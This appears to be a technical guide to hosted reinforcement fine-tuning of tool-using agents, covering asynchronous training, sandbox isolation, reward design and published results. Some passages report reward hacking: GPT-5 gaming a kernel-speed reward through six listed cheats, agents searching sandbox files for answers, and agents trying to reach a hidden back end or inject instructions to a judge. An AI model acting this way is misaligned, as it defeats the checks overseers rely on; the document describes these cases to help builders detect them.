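The sampler and trainer usually run different software, which may add the same numbers in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A language model does billions of such operations, so small differences can build up.

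The sampler and the trainer may also store numbers in different formats. In several of Chen and colleagues' runs, the sampler used an 8-bit format to save time and memory, while the trainer used a 16-bit one. Mixture-of-experts models also have the expert-routing problem that Fireworks and Together correct for.

This disagreement also affects synchronous training. Lu and colleagues correct for it with an importance ratio capped at a value such as 5. They also sample at a temperature of 1, without restricting the choice to the most likely tokens, because other settings would change the probabilities that the sampler records. A customer who lowers the temperature to get tidier rollouts could cause the same problem on a service that doesn't adjust for it.

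Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide for Tinker customers, recommends monitoring the KL divergence between sampler and trainer, which measures how much their probabilities differ. In the company's experience, training is stable when this divergence stays below 0.01. Prime-rl reports the difference separately for each range of staleness. If the difference is large even for tokens sampled from the current weights, the cause is numerical, and a stricter staleness limit won't fix it.

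### Measured speed-ups and their effect on scores

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on software bugs and Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. They measured total training time as they added each method:

| Method | Software bugs | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, all rollouts wait on each turn | 10.22 hours | 13.37 hours |
| Synchronous, each rollout proceeds separately | 8.32 | 8.44 |
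| The same, with extra rollouts | 7.66 | 7.85 |
| Asynchronous, each rollout proceeds separately | 6.09 | 5.87 |
| The same, with extra rollouts | 5.65 | 4.91 |

The complete system was 1.81 times as fast on software bugs and 2.72 times as fast on ALFWorld. Letting each rollout proceed separately accounted for 42 percent of the time saved on software bugs and 58 percent on ALFWorld, without any stale rollouts. Starting extra rollouts, 153 for each batch of 128, saved another 7 to 16 percent.

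The evidence on how asynchronous training affects scores is weaker because it comes from mathematics problems rather than tool-using agents. Asynchronous training reached about the same accuracy as synchronous training with a lag of up to two or eight steps, even with ordinary GRPO.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture of agent tasks using 128 GPUs and recorded how long it took to reach a validation score of 0.85. Their system was 2.05 times as fast as an improved synchronous one. A simpler asynchronous system was 1.52 times as fast as the same synchronous one, so part of the gain came from other changes, such as running each task on the type of GPU best suited to it. Allowing a lag of two steps instead of one helped early in training but slowed progress later. The time needed to reach a given score is therefore a better comparison for customers than training steps per hour,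 which can improve while the model learns less from each step.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more serious problem in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, where ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 asynchronous training steps. Training became stable when they calculated each token's probability ratio from the sampler's recorded probabilities and ignored tokens whose ratio fell outside a fixed range.

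Hou and colleagues' results may differ from those of Lu and colleagues because Hou and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on much longer tasks with tools. Their ordinary version of GRPO also calculated the ratio from the latest old weights, although a single rollout could come from several versions of the weights. The successful mathematics runs are therefore weak evidence that uncorrected training is safe for long agent tasks.

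Hou and colleagues then removed groups by generating only one rollout per task. A second model predicts the expected reward, which replaces the group's average when calculating the advantage. No rollout has to wait for the rest of its group, but the second model needs extra memory and training. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the model scored 23.0 percent before training, 27.0 percent after training with corrected GRPO, and 29.8 percent after training with the new method. With one attempt per problem, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the difference between the two methods could be chance. The new method also scored about four points higher than corrected GRPO on each of four mathematics benchmarks, which makes a real improvement more likely. Z.ai used it to train its open-weight model GLM-5.2.

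Asynchronous training can't compensate for a sampler that is too slow overall. In Chen and colleagues' coding runs, the trainer often had nothing to do:

| Model | Trainer GPUs | Sampler GPUs | Maximum length in tokens | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 32K | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 64K | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32 to 48 | 24 | 128K | 30% to 60% |
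| Qwen3-235B Thinking, with paused rollouts | 32 | 64 | 32K | 60% |

In the first two runs, generating text took most of the rollout time, so faster tools would have helped only a little. In the GLM-5 run, easy tasks made the delay worse because on 55 percent of the problems every rollout succeeded, and the system discarded those groups. Harder tasks would have given the trainer more useful rollouts from the same hardware.

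### What customers can change on each service

| Remedy | Agent RFT | Tinker | Prime Intellect's Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster tools and saved results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on turns or tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of simultaneous rollouts | No documented setting | Yes, in the script | The service manages it |
| Extra rollouts | No documented setting | Yes, in the script | On by default |
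| Asynchronous training | No documented setting | Yes | The service manages it |
| New weights during a rollout | No documented setting | No built-in support as of late 2025 | The service manages it |
| Correction for stale rollouts | No documented setting | Yes | Only when self-hosting prime-rl |

With Agent RFT, customers mainly have to reduce waiting by improving their own servers. Fireworks AI recommends saving tool results for reuse where possible, which works well for a search over a fixed collection but not for a command whose result depends on earlier edits. Customers should also set their own time limit on each tool call, well below the service's ten-minute limit. If a command runs too long, the server can report this to the model, which can then try something else.

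Tinker customers can start with what Thinking Machines calls streaming minibatches. The script sends each part of a batch to the trainer as soon as enough rollouts have finished, but still uses only rollouts from the current weights. For long and uneven rollouts, the script can also train asynchronously and discard rollouts that are too old. The company recommends starting with an age limit of fewer than five training steps. Both features were experimental and off by default in late 2025. Because the script requests each turn separately, it could probably also switch to a newer snapshot between turns, but the customer would have to write and test this.

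Thinking Machines Lab warns that training on a small batch takes as long as training on a large one because of Tinker's shared clock cycles. Reducing the batch size can therefore shorten the wait for rollouts but won't speed up the update.

Fireworks AI offers a similar asynchronous loop, also experimental, that lets customers limit staleness and the number of simultaneous rollouts. Even with a staleness limit of zero, the trainer can start on a completed group while other rollouts in the batch continue. SageMaker customers can choose a lag of zero to ten training steps (the default is three), but the service's limit of 96 simultaneous rollouts may matter more. In the earlier example, 96 rollouts would make only 9.6 calls a second, so a batch of 1,024 would take about 36 minutes even if no rollouts were slow.

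Prime Intellect manages the overlap between sampler and trainer in Lab. Customers can shorten rollouts, speed up their tools and request a larger container if the environment's code needs more processing power. These settings belong to the shared LoRA service, which Prime Intellect scheduled to stop accepting new runs on 8 October 2026 as it moved customers to dedicated runs. The dedicated service's settings may differ, so a customer starting now would need to check them. Customers who need to set the staleness limit or the correction formula themselves can run prime-rl on their own or rented GPUs.

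## What must the customer's environment do for the training to work?

Slow tools mainly make training slower and more expensive. A faulty environment can do more harm, because a reward of 0 looks the same whether the model made a bad decision or a server crashed.

### Every rollout in a group needs the same start

An advantage compares a rollout with the rest of its group, so it reflects the model's choices only if all the rollouts had the same chances. Suppose each reward is the sum of q, which depends on what the model did, and d, which depends on how easy the starting state made the task. The advantage of rollout i is then:

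Aᵢ = (qᵢ − mean(q)) + (dᵢ − mean(d))

If every rollout starts from the same state, d is constant and the second bracket is zero. Otherwise, the advantage also depends on how favorable the rollout's starting state was.

Suppose four rollouts share one database, and in each the agent has to refund the same order. The quickest rollout refunds it, and the other three fail because the order has already been refunded. The quickest gets an advantage of 0.75, and the others get −0.25 each. If all four made identical decisions, the advantages cancel out and the model learns nothing. But the quickest may have finished first because it didn't check the customer's identity, in which case the model learns to skip the check.

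Different tasks can start from different states, because the trainer compares rewards only among rollouts of the same task. *ME-VLM* (2026), a report on a model for embodied agents, describes giving each rollout its own sandbox or simulator and starting rollouts of the same task from equivalent snapshots, which fix the tools, software and environment state.

The starting state includes things a customer can easily overlook, such as running processes, browser logins, the system clock's date and any remaining quota with an outside service. If eight rollouts share a quota of 100 map searches, the faster ones may use it up, and the slower ones would then get errors.

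### Giving each rollout its own state

With Agent RFT, the customer's server can use the rollout identifier to manage a sandbox:

1. When a call arrives with a new identifier, the server creates a sandbox from a saved snapshot.
2. It sends later calls with that identifier to the same sandbox.
3. When the grading request arrives, it scores the final state and deletes the sandbox.
4. A timer deletes any sandbox whose grading request never comes.

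The grader also has to handle rollouts in which the model answers without calling any tools, since those rollouts will have no sandbox. Cognition, which makes coding agents, gave each rollout a separate virtual machine, according to Zi and Hang.

Training libraries can do some of this work. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a trainer that creates one environment object per rollout and resets it at the start. But that object may only be a connection to a shared server, and OpenEnv servers accept one session at a time by default, which makes training fail. Before raising the limit, the customer should check that sessions on the server don't share data.

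Large databases are harder to reset than small sandboxes. Giving each of 1,024 simultaneous rollouts its own copy of a 5 GB database would take about 5 TB. Copy-on-write storage, which keeps one original and saves only each rollout's changes, needs much less. Rollouts can also share one database if each has its own fictional customers and orders and no tool can search across rollouts.

The server also has to remove old sandboxes reliably. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for agent training, reports a 20-step run that created 1,281 sandboxes and left none behind. In a stress test, however, cancelled creation requests left sandboxes behind.

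Isolation has to protect the host machines too. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), an account of DeepSeek's sandbox system, reports that agents' ordinary commands and mistakes caused infrastructure failures. Agents also searched the platform's files for leftover answers, so customers should keep reference answers and scoring code outside the sandbox.

### Parallel and repeated calls

A model can make several tool calls in one turn, and these can collide even if each rollout has its own sandbox. Suppose a warehouse has 10 units in stock and the model makes two calls that each reserve 3. If both calls read 10 before either changes it, both write 7, although the right answer is 4. Whether this happens depends on timing, so identical model output can get different rewards. The server should run calls that change something one at a time, in the order the model wrote them. Read-only calls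 can run in parallel as long as no change is in progress.

When the environment can't run all of the model's calls at once, it should return a clear message saying so. *QwenGyre* (2026), which describes a training system for very long tasks, examines a rollout in which the model tried to start four sub-agents but the harness allowed only two. The other two calls returned a message about the limit, and the model started the remaining work in later calls.

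Retries can repeat an action. Suppose the server issues a refund but the connection breaks before its reply arrives. When the service retries the call, the server may issue a second refund. To avoid this, the server can save each result and return it if the same request arrives again. This works well only if each call has its own identifier. With just a rollout identifier, the server can't distinguish a retry from a new request by the model for a second refund.

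Recovery from a crash must restore the sandbox as well as the conversation, because otherwise the text may describe edits that the sandbox no longer contains. *Belayer* (2026) describes a recovery system for agent training that resumes only from points where it has saved the files and running processes together with the matching text.

### Tools that change the real world

If an agent sends one email per rollout, a run of 51,200 rollouts sends 51,200 emails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, requires web agents that can take such actions to be trained on a sandboxed copy, on a mocked back end or in dry-run mode, and never on the live system. The agent can access the live system only in production, where limits apply and a person confirms risky actions.

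A good substitute for a live tool still has effects within the rollout. An email tool can write to an outbox in the sandbox, where the grader can read the message. A deletion tool can remove a record from a copy of the data. A refund tool can change the balance in that copy, but it should also reject a refund larger than the original payment. If it always reports success, the model won't learn to handle a rejection.

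The agent also needs tools that help it decide whether to act. In Microsoft's example, an agent that escalates problems to a colleague can't learn when to escalate unless it has a tool for checking whether the colleague is available. Microsoft also recommends that graders require important intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it.

Even read-only tools can affect the outside world. A training run may use up a paid search quota or slow down a database that real customers depend on.

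### Live tools, copies, mocks and simulators

| Option | Where results come from | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live tools | The real system | Real data and real errors | Side effects and changing data |
| Copy of production | The same software with saved data | Realistic and resettable | Storage, privacy and ageing data |
| Mocked tools | Fixed replies or a small program | Fast and repeatable | Covers only what the developer anticipated |
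| Simulated tools | A language model that writes plausible replies | Works for many tools with little engineering | May invent facts or contradict itself |

Hang trusts mocks to teach an agent to make well-formed tool calls but not to reason about search results, though he cites no experiment to support this. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests he is too pessimistic about mocks that run real code, but his warning still applies to searches of a company's own documents.

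*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turned programming exercises into about 13,000 environments with artificial tools. In one, the model has to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list, but each tool call reveals only one number. Training on these environments raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on τ-Bench, a separate benchmark of tool use. The model had to use each result to choose its next call, so it probably learned more than how to format calls.

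In these environments, a program calculates every result from stored data, so the results stay consistent. A customer can do the same for a billing system by writing mock tools that read and change a small database. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) says that building such tools reliably usually takes a lot of manual work.

Simulating tools with a language model avoids most of that work. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, calls simulation the dominant way to reduce the burden of maintaining real tools. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning can run on simulated feedback without a real environment. Simulation can also be faster. *GTM* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate tool outputs, which can process calls in batches and return results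 sooner than traditional web requests do.

A simulator can contradict its earlier results if it doesn't receive the full history of calls. The simulator in *PhGPO* (2026) receives the task, the current call and a shortened history of recent calls, then writes a plausible result. If the agent deleted a file before that history begins, a later call might still find the file. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also lists invented results and inconsistent states among the common problems of simulated environments.

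Some evidence contradicts Hang's view even for tools whose output needs careful reading. *GenEnv* (2025) cites work in which agents trained on simulated user interfaces rivalled agents trained on real ones. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes an earlier system, ZeroSearch, that trains search agents with a language model in place of the search engine.

A language model may have learned enough public facts to imitate a web search, but not the contents of a company's private files. Even for the Intel question, it might generate a report with a false five-year return of 96 percent. An agent that read this report correctly would answer 96 percent and score 0, because the reference answer is 114.

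For a fixed document collection, the simplest solution is to copy the real search index, and all rollouts can share one copy. Database-backed mocks suit tools that change records. A language-model simulator is most useful for early practice with tools that are expensive or unavailable.

### What a failed rollout teaches

The KwaiKAT Team audited early rollouts and found that about 16 percent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. Nearly full disks caused timeouts that ruined 6 to 7 percent of rollouts. Wrong system settings corrupted the scoring of another 6 to 7 percent of samples, effectively flipping their rewards. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2 percent and training collapses became about ten times rarer.

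Flipped rewards can be especially harmful on hard tasks. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the model should learn nothing from them. But if random errors flip 6.5 percent of rewards, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one of the eight failures scores 1. A single false success gets an advantage of 0.875, or 2.65 after dividing by the standard deviation. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lone success in a group of n gets a standardized advantage of √(n − 1).

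Timeouts are more complicated because either the model or the server may be responsible. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed and four fail, and two of the failures time out because the model started a command that never ends. The advantages depend on how the service treats these two:

| Treatment | Group mean | Each success | Each wrong answer | Each timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
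| Discarded | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | None |

Discarding the timeouts reduces each success's advantage by a third and leaves the endless command unpenalized. If all four failures had timed out, only successes would remain, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

A zero reward is the better choice here, but it does harm when the server causes the failure. Suppose six of eight rollouts would have succeeded, but the server crashes during two of those six. If the crashed rollouts get zeros, the mean reward is 0.5 and each of the two has an advantage of −0.5. Without the crashes, each would have had an advantage of +0.25.

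Scoring crashed rollouts as zero also discourages long rollouts. Suppose each tool call has a 1 percent chance of crashing the sandbox. A careful strategy uses 40 calls and succeeds 90 percent of the time if nothing crashes, while a hasty one uses 5 calls and succeeds 65 percent of the time. With zeros for crashes, their average rewards are 0.60 and 0.62, so training slightly favours the worse strategy. Discarding the crashed rollouts would preserve the careful strategy's advantage.

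Pu and colleagues handle failures according to their cause. If the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory, the rollout scores zero. If the server was at fault, they remove the rollout before calculating the group's mean score. Their runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, had stalled at a score of about 47 because of environment faults. After they stabilized the servers, comparable runs reached 73 to 74. They can't say how much of the improvement came from the scoring rule, and they didn't record how many rollouts it removed.

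The customer can't always tell whether the model or the environment caused a failure, so it needs a default. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model, describes a fixed list of system errors. The training system retries a rollout that hits a listed error. If it still can't get a verdict, it leaves the rollout out of both the group's statistics and the update. The run stops if too many rollouts remain unjudged. All other failures count against the model, which makes it harder for the model to escape a penalty by crashing its environment in an unexpected way.

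A timeout doesn't prove that the task failed, because the agent may have finished the work and then spent too long checking it. In the evaluation data behind *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, 11.8 percent of graded timeouts passed. If the sandbox still exists, the grader should examine what the agent left there before giving it a zero.

Showing an error to the model is best when the model can act on it, such as by correcting an argument or trying a faster command. Hugging Face's library does this automatically for errors that a tool raises. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) measured a similar approach, which repaired malformed calls where possible and otherwise returned an error message. It raised the average reward from 0.699 to 0.711, but only at test time, so the result doesn't show how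 to handle errors during training.

When a tool fails permanently partway through a rollout, the earlier turns may still be useful. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), which describes training for search agents, removes the learning signal after a fatal tool failure and keeps sound earlier steps from being penalized. A Tinker customer could do something similar by setting the advantages of tokens after the failure to zero.

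The customer's own time limit on tool calls, recommended earlier to save time, also keeps Foundry from discarding a rollout when a command never finishes, so the grader can still score it.

### Public endpoints and passwords

An Agent RFT endpoint should check the secret key and accept only encrypted requests. The key doesn't protect against the model, because the model's calls also carry it, so the account behind each endpoint should have access only to the training copy. The customer can create that account for the run and close it afterwards.

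Tool results need protection too, because everything a tool returns goes to the hosting company. If a terminal tool can open a file containing a password, the password may end up in the record of the rollout. Customers should keep such files out of the sandbox and block network access that the task doesn't need. Microsoft blocks network connections by default in Foundry's sandboxes for hosted agents, so that a tool call can't send a secret elsewhere (Microsoft, 2026).

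SageMaker customers can avoid some of this exposure by setting up a small forwarding function that passes tasks to the agent. SageMaker then needs neither direct access to their infrastructure nor their credentials.

### Data that changes during a run

Suppose a training task asks how many orders are overdue, and the reference answer is 37. A week later the right answer is 41, so every correct rollout scores 0. If the number changes while a group is running, two equally good rollouts can get different rewards. The average reward may also rise or fall over several days for reasons unrelated to training.

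Software changes cause similar problems. Fireworks AI warns that a tool may update without notice or an outside service may start returning data in a different format. It recommends pinning every tool to one version. The customer should also keep the environment's date constant, because otherwise a search for orders from the last 30 days returns different results each day.

Freezing the data lets the customer rule out data changes as a cause of differences between runs, though two runs will still differ because the model chooses tokens partly at random. With live tools, the customer can retest the original model at the end of the run. If its score has changed by more than chance would explain, the environment has probably changed. A frozen copy eventually becomes outdated, so the customer should also test the finished agent on recent data.

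### Checks before paying for training

A customer can do most of these checks with a few dozen tasks and an untrained model:

- Reset one task twice, replay the same tool calls, and compare the results and rewards. The KwaiKAT Team accepts a coding environment only if it finds more than 90 percent of the expected tests and gives the same results across runs.
- Score a known correct solution, an empty answer and a plausible wrong answer. If there is no known solution, a language model can try to write one. Du and colleagues generate ten programs that call the tools and keep the environment if any of them passes every test.
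- Make sure that a pass requires an explicit success message. A test program that crashes early may report no failures either.
- Measure the untrained model's success rate. Microsoft suggests using 10 to 100 examples, and Fireworks AI looks for about 20 percent success. At that rate, 83 percent of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. At 5 percent success, only 34 percent do, but groups of 32 raise this to 81 percent.
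- If a technical fault interrupts this test, rerun the whole block of tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) explains that difficult attempts often run longer and are more exposed to faults, so replacing only the interrupted ones can inflate the score.
- Run as many rollouts at once as training will use. If none of 300 independent rollouts has an infrastructure failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent.
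- Stop a sandbox, delay a tool beyond its time limit and return a faulty response. Check whether each rollout gets a zero, disappears or continues with an error message, and whether that is the intended result.
- Look for leftover sandboxes, and search the production logs for any email, refund or deletion that came from the test.

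## What gains have been measured, and how strong is the evidence?

Most published gains from hosted agent training are about 5 to 14 percentage points. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the training service, sell training data or use the trained model in their own products. The most detailed study, which used Tinker, found improvements even with tools the agent hadn't trained on, but some of its coding gains were small or absent outside the training setup.

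### OpenAI's customer results

OpenAI staff described seven Agent RFT customers in talks in late 2025. Hang and Zhou covered Cognition, Qodo, Cosine and Mako, which all make coding tools. Zi and Hang added Ambience, Genspark and Rogo.

| Customer and task | Tools | Training data | Reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition: choose which files to edit | Shell commands that search and read code | About 100 user requests, later 1,000 | F1 on the chosen files | Up 5 points, later 10; planning cut from 8–10 steps to 4 |
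| Qodo: answer questions about large codebases | Search and retrieval | About 1,000 questions from eight codebases | Share of relevant facts found | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Cosine: write code for large companies | 30, including a terminal and browser | Not given | Zero unless the tests pass | "State of the art" on several benchmarks, without scores |
| Mako: write fast code for graphics processors | Not given | About 100 programs | Correctness and speed | Best of three samples beat the state of the art by 72% |
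| Ambience: find the billing code for a diagnosis | Not given | Not given | Not given | F1 up 5 points; responses 18% faster |
| Genspark: make presentations | Data retrieval and slide tools | Not given | Not given | Very bad cases improved by 88% |
| Rogo: analyse financial documents | Retrieval from several sources | Not given | A language-model judge with expert criteria | Attribution to evidence improved by 21% |

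Cognition trained the planning phase of its coding agent, Devin, in which the agent decides which files to change. Each training example paired a user's request with the files that the user actually edited. The reward, F1, penalizes both missing files and unnecessary ones:

F1 = 2 × correct files chosen / (files chosen + files the user edited)

If the user edited four files and the agent chooses three, two of which are correct, F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. Choosing all 500 files in a codebase would include the right four but score only 0.016. The virtual machine that ran each rollout also graded the agent's answer.

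The agent learned to make many tool calls in parallel at the start, which shortened its planning. Zhou doesn't say whether the gains of 5 and 10 points are in F1 or some other measure. If the two gains are comparable, ten times as much data doubled the gain, so each further example will probably help a customer less.

Qodo's agent missed 26 percent of the relevant facts after training, down from 32 percent. It also used 10 to 15 percent fewer tool-call steps and sent half as many tokens to its tools, even though a reward for finding facts doesn't by itself discourage an agent from retrieving everything it can. Most questions took two to four calls after training, whereas before it the agent occasionally made more than 15 for one question.

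Ambience's agent chooses among 70,000 billing codes. Zi says that human experts may disagree about some cases, which limits the possible score. OpenAI advises customers to check that qualified experts agree on the answers before training, so the task fits its guidance poorly. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports an earlier gain of 12 points for Ambience over physicians, from single-turn training. The newer 5-point gain is presumably relative to an untrained model, so it isn't necessarily worse.

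The results for Genspark and Rogo are harder to interpret because they are percentages without a starting point. A 21 percent improvement could mean that correct attribution rose from 50 to 60.5 percent or from 80 to 96.8 percent. Genspark's 88 percent applies only to its worst earlier outputs, some of which would probably have improved on a second attempt without any training.

### When most rollouts fail

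Cosine first gave its agent partial credit for attempting a task, but the agent improved its coding style and tone instead of producing working code. The company then gave no reward unless the code passed its tests. The reward for passing code could be higher if the agent had checked its own work, and was lower if a second model found the code verbose or unprofessional.

A strict reward like this can leave the model with little to learn from. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all n rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

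| Success rate | All 8 rollouts fail | All 32 rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% |

Cosine responded by increasing the batch size and computing power. Zhou doesn't say whether this meant larger groups or more tasks per batch, but the choice matters. At a 5 percent success rate, 256 rollouts produce about 11 groups with at least one success when split into groups of 8, and about 6 when split into groups of 32. A customer with plenty of tasks therefore gets more useful groups by adding tasks. Larger groups make more sense when tasks are scarce, because each task is more likely to produce at least one success, though one pass through the tasks takes four times as many rollouts with groups of 32 as with groups of 8.

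Partial credit can also help if it measures real progress. In InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC* (2025), Hang recommends continuous rewards over binary ones. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, combined partial credit with a strict test in two of their training runs on Tinker:

reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

Here c is the share of criteria the answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, an answer that meets eight scores 0.53, one that meets nine scores 0.60, and one that meets all ten scores 1. The model therefore gets a little credit for each additional criterion and much more for the last one.

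A model that almost never succeeds may need supervised training before reinforcement learning. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model that rarely completed enough of a long task to earn a pass/fail reward. The researchers first trained it on 3,000 high-scoring rollouts from a stronger model. They then ran reinforcement learning on 363 tasks, with eight rollouts per task and a reward equal to the share of criteria met.

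### How Mako's model cheated

Mako trained GPT-5 to write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The company published its own account under the name Makora in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a kernel that produces the same output, preferably in less time.

A wrong kernel scores zero. A correct one gets this reward, where s is its speed relative to the code from PyTorch's own compiler:

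reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8))

A correct kernel at half the compiler's speed scores 0.43, one at the same speed scores 0.55, and one at twice the speed scores 0.77. Without further checks, a model could therefore get about half the maximum score by calling PyTorch's existing code instead of writing a kernel.

Early in training, GPT-5 found this shortcut and several others. Zhou counts seven kinds of cheating, while Tehrani and colleagues list six. Mako added two checks. The first starts at the program's entry point, follows every function that the code refers to, and gives a reward of zero unless it reaches at least one kernel. From its design, it should catch only two of the six:

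| What the model did | Would the first check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Called the existing PyTorch operation | Yes |
| Wrote a kernel but never used it | Yes |
| Wrote a kernel that only copies its input | No |
| Used kernels to add zeros or multiply by one | No |
| Ran a kernel and ignored its output | No |
| Put the kernel in a branch that never runs | No, because the check follows both branches |

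For the rest, Mako used GPT-5 as a judge. The judge's prompt lists the known kinds of cheating and lets it flag new ones. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how many cheats the judge misses.

Other customers need different checks. In Mehta and Chen's training environment for office tools, an agent gets −0.25 for trying to reach the environment's hidden back end or to insert instructions for the judge. In another of their environments, the judge is instructed not to treat an answer's statement that it meets a criterion as evidence. The hosting company can't supply these rules because they depend on what the customer's grader has access to and what its tools can do.

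### What Mako's results measure

After training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel on its first attempt for 77.0 percent of 264 test problems, up from 43.7 percent. Among OpenAI customer results with a clear baseline, this 33-point gain is the largest. Speed improved less. The share of problems on which the model beat PyTorch's compiler rose from 14.8 to 21.8 percent, and the kernels' average speed rose from 0.73 to 0.81 times the compiler's. This pattern fits the reward, which gives at least 0.31 for any correct kernel but only 0.12 more for raising its speed from half the compiler's to the same as the compiler's.

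OpenAI presents Mako as an Agent RFT customer, but Tehrani and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that training with tool calls was still in progress. They had given the model tools only after training, which raised its success rate after three attempts from 83.7 to 91.3 percent. The 33-point gain is therefore good evidence for reinforcement fine-tuning with a carefully protected grader, but not for training with live tools.

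OpenAI's 72 percent result isn't comparable with these scores. Zhou says Mako generated three samples, chose the best, and beat the state of the art by 72 percent, but he doesn't name the benchmark, the competitor or the measure. Choosing the best of three samples raises almost any system's score. A model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5 percent of the time, so a fair comparison would give the competitor three attempts too.

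In the company's paper, a similar number, 72.9 percent, is the share of problems on which its complete agent, MakoraGenerate, beat PyTorch's compiler. That agent searches through many candidate kernels. If OpenAI's figure refers to an earlier version of this result, it means Mako beat the compiler on 72 percent of problems, not that its kernels were 72 percent faster.

The paper also gives a less flattering picture of training on 100 examples. Tehrani and colleagues tested several versions of the model on 166 problems:

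| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 without training | 60 |
| After 100 randomly chosen examples | 68 |
| After 100 examples from the same benchmark as the test | 94 |
| After 1,000 examples | 97 |

The 100 random examples added only eight solved problems, which could partly be chance. The 100 examples that closely resembled the test worked almost as well as 1,000 from the general collection. Hang says some unnamed customers succeeded with only ten examples, but such success probably depends on how closely the examples match the work the agent will do.

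These numbers don't quite fit the headline result. The 1,000-example model solved 97 of the 166 problems, so even if it solved all the others, its total would be about 195 of 264, compared with about 203 for the headline model. The two tests must have used different models or different conditions, and the paper doesn't explain which.

### TensorZero's less favourable test

TensorZero, which makes software for running and fine-tuning language models, tested OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in 2025. *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* (Jesson) compares the fine-tuned model with the original o4-mini and with GPT-4.1 mini after supervised fine-tuning.

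| Task | Training data | Cost of reinforcement fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find names of people, places and organizations in text | 10 examples | $65 | Better than untrained o4-mini, but worse than supervised training on more data |
| Complete tasks in a terminal | 17 model replies from 2 conversations | $169 | Better than untrained o4-mini; supervised training made things worse |
| Help retail customers | 23 model replies from 2 conversations | $202 | Worse than untrained o4-mini and than supervised training |

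Reinforcement fine-tuning cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning on the same data. OpenAI charged $100 an hour for training, plus a fee for the grading model that made up about a quarter of the bill. Jesson estimates that training on all 3,866 replies in the retail dataset would have cost about $10,600. He couldn't have run that job because OpenAI's content filters rejected parts of the public datasets.

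TensorZero has a commercial interest in fine-tuning software, though not an obvious one in making reinforcement fine-tuning look bad. A larger problem is that the test predates tool calls in training. During training, the model wrote one reply to a recorded conversation, and a language model compared it with a reply from a successful conversation. The model never acted on an environment while it trained, so the test doesn't show how Agent RFT would have performed.

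The retail grader also had a confusing scale. It gave 0.5 to a reply that "equals the reference" but 1.0 to an optimal reply that was "equal or superior" to the reference, so a judge could give either score to a reply that matched the reference. Such scoring differences can dominate the advantages when a group's replies are similar. With so little training data, the choice of conversations could also explain the decline. Jesson wanted to investigate but found further experiments too expensive.

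### Do agents improve outside their training tasks?

Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, on five of Surge AI's datasets, using a separate LoRA run on Tinker for each. Agents used tools in four of the runs. The researchers then tested each trained model and the untrained model on the same tasks, with the same harness and settings.

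| Training tasks | Test | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated office tools | AutomationBench | 14.8% | 27.5% | +12.7 (9.3 to 16.2) |
| Simulated office tools | HANDBOOK.md | 54.8% | 67.6% | +12.8 (9.5 to 16.2) |
| Questions about PDFs | GDP.pdf | 10.4% | 24.2% | +13.8 (7.8 to 20.2) |
| Questions about PDFs | AutomationBench | 13.5% | 21.5% | +8.0 (5.2 to 11.0) |
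| Reading charts | Chartography, with tools | 39.4% | 50.6% | +11.2 (7.5 to 15.0) |
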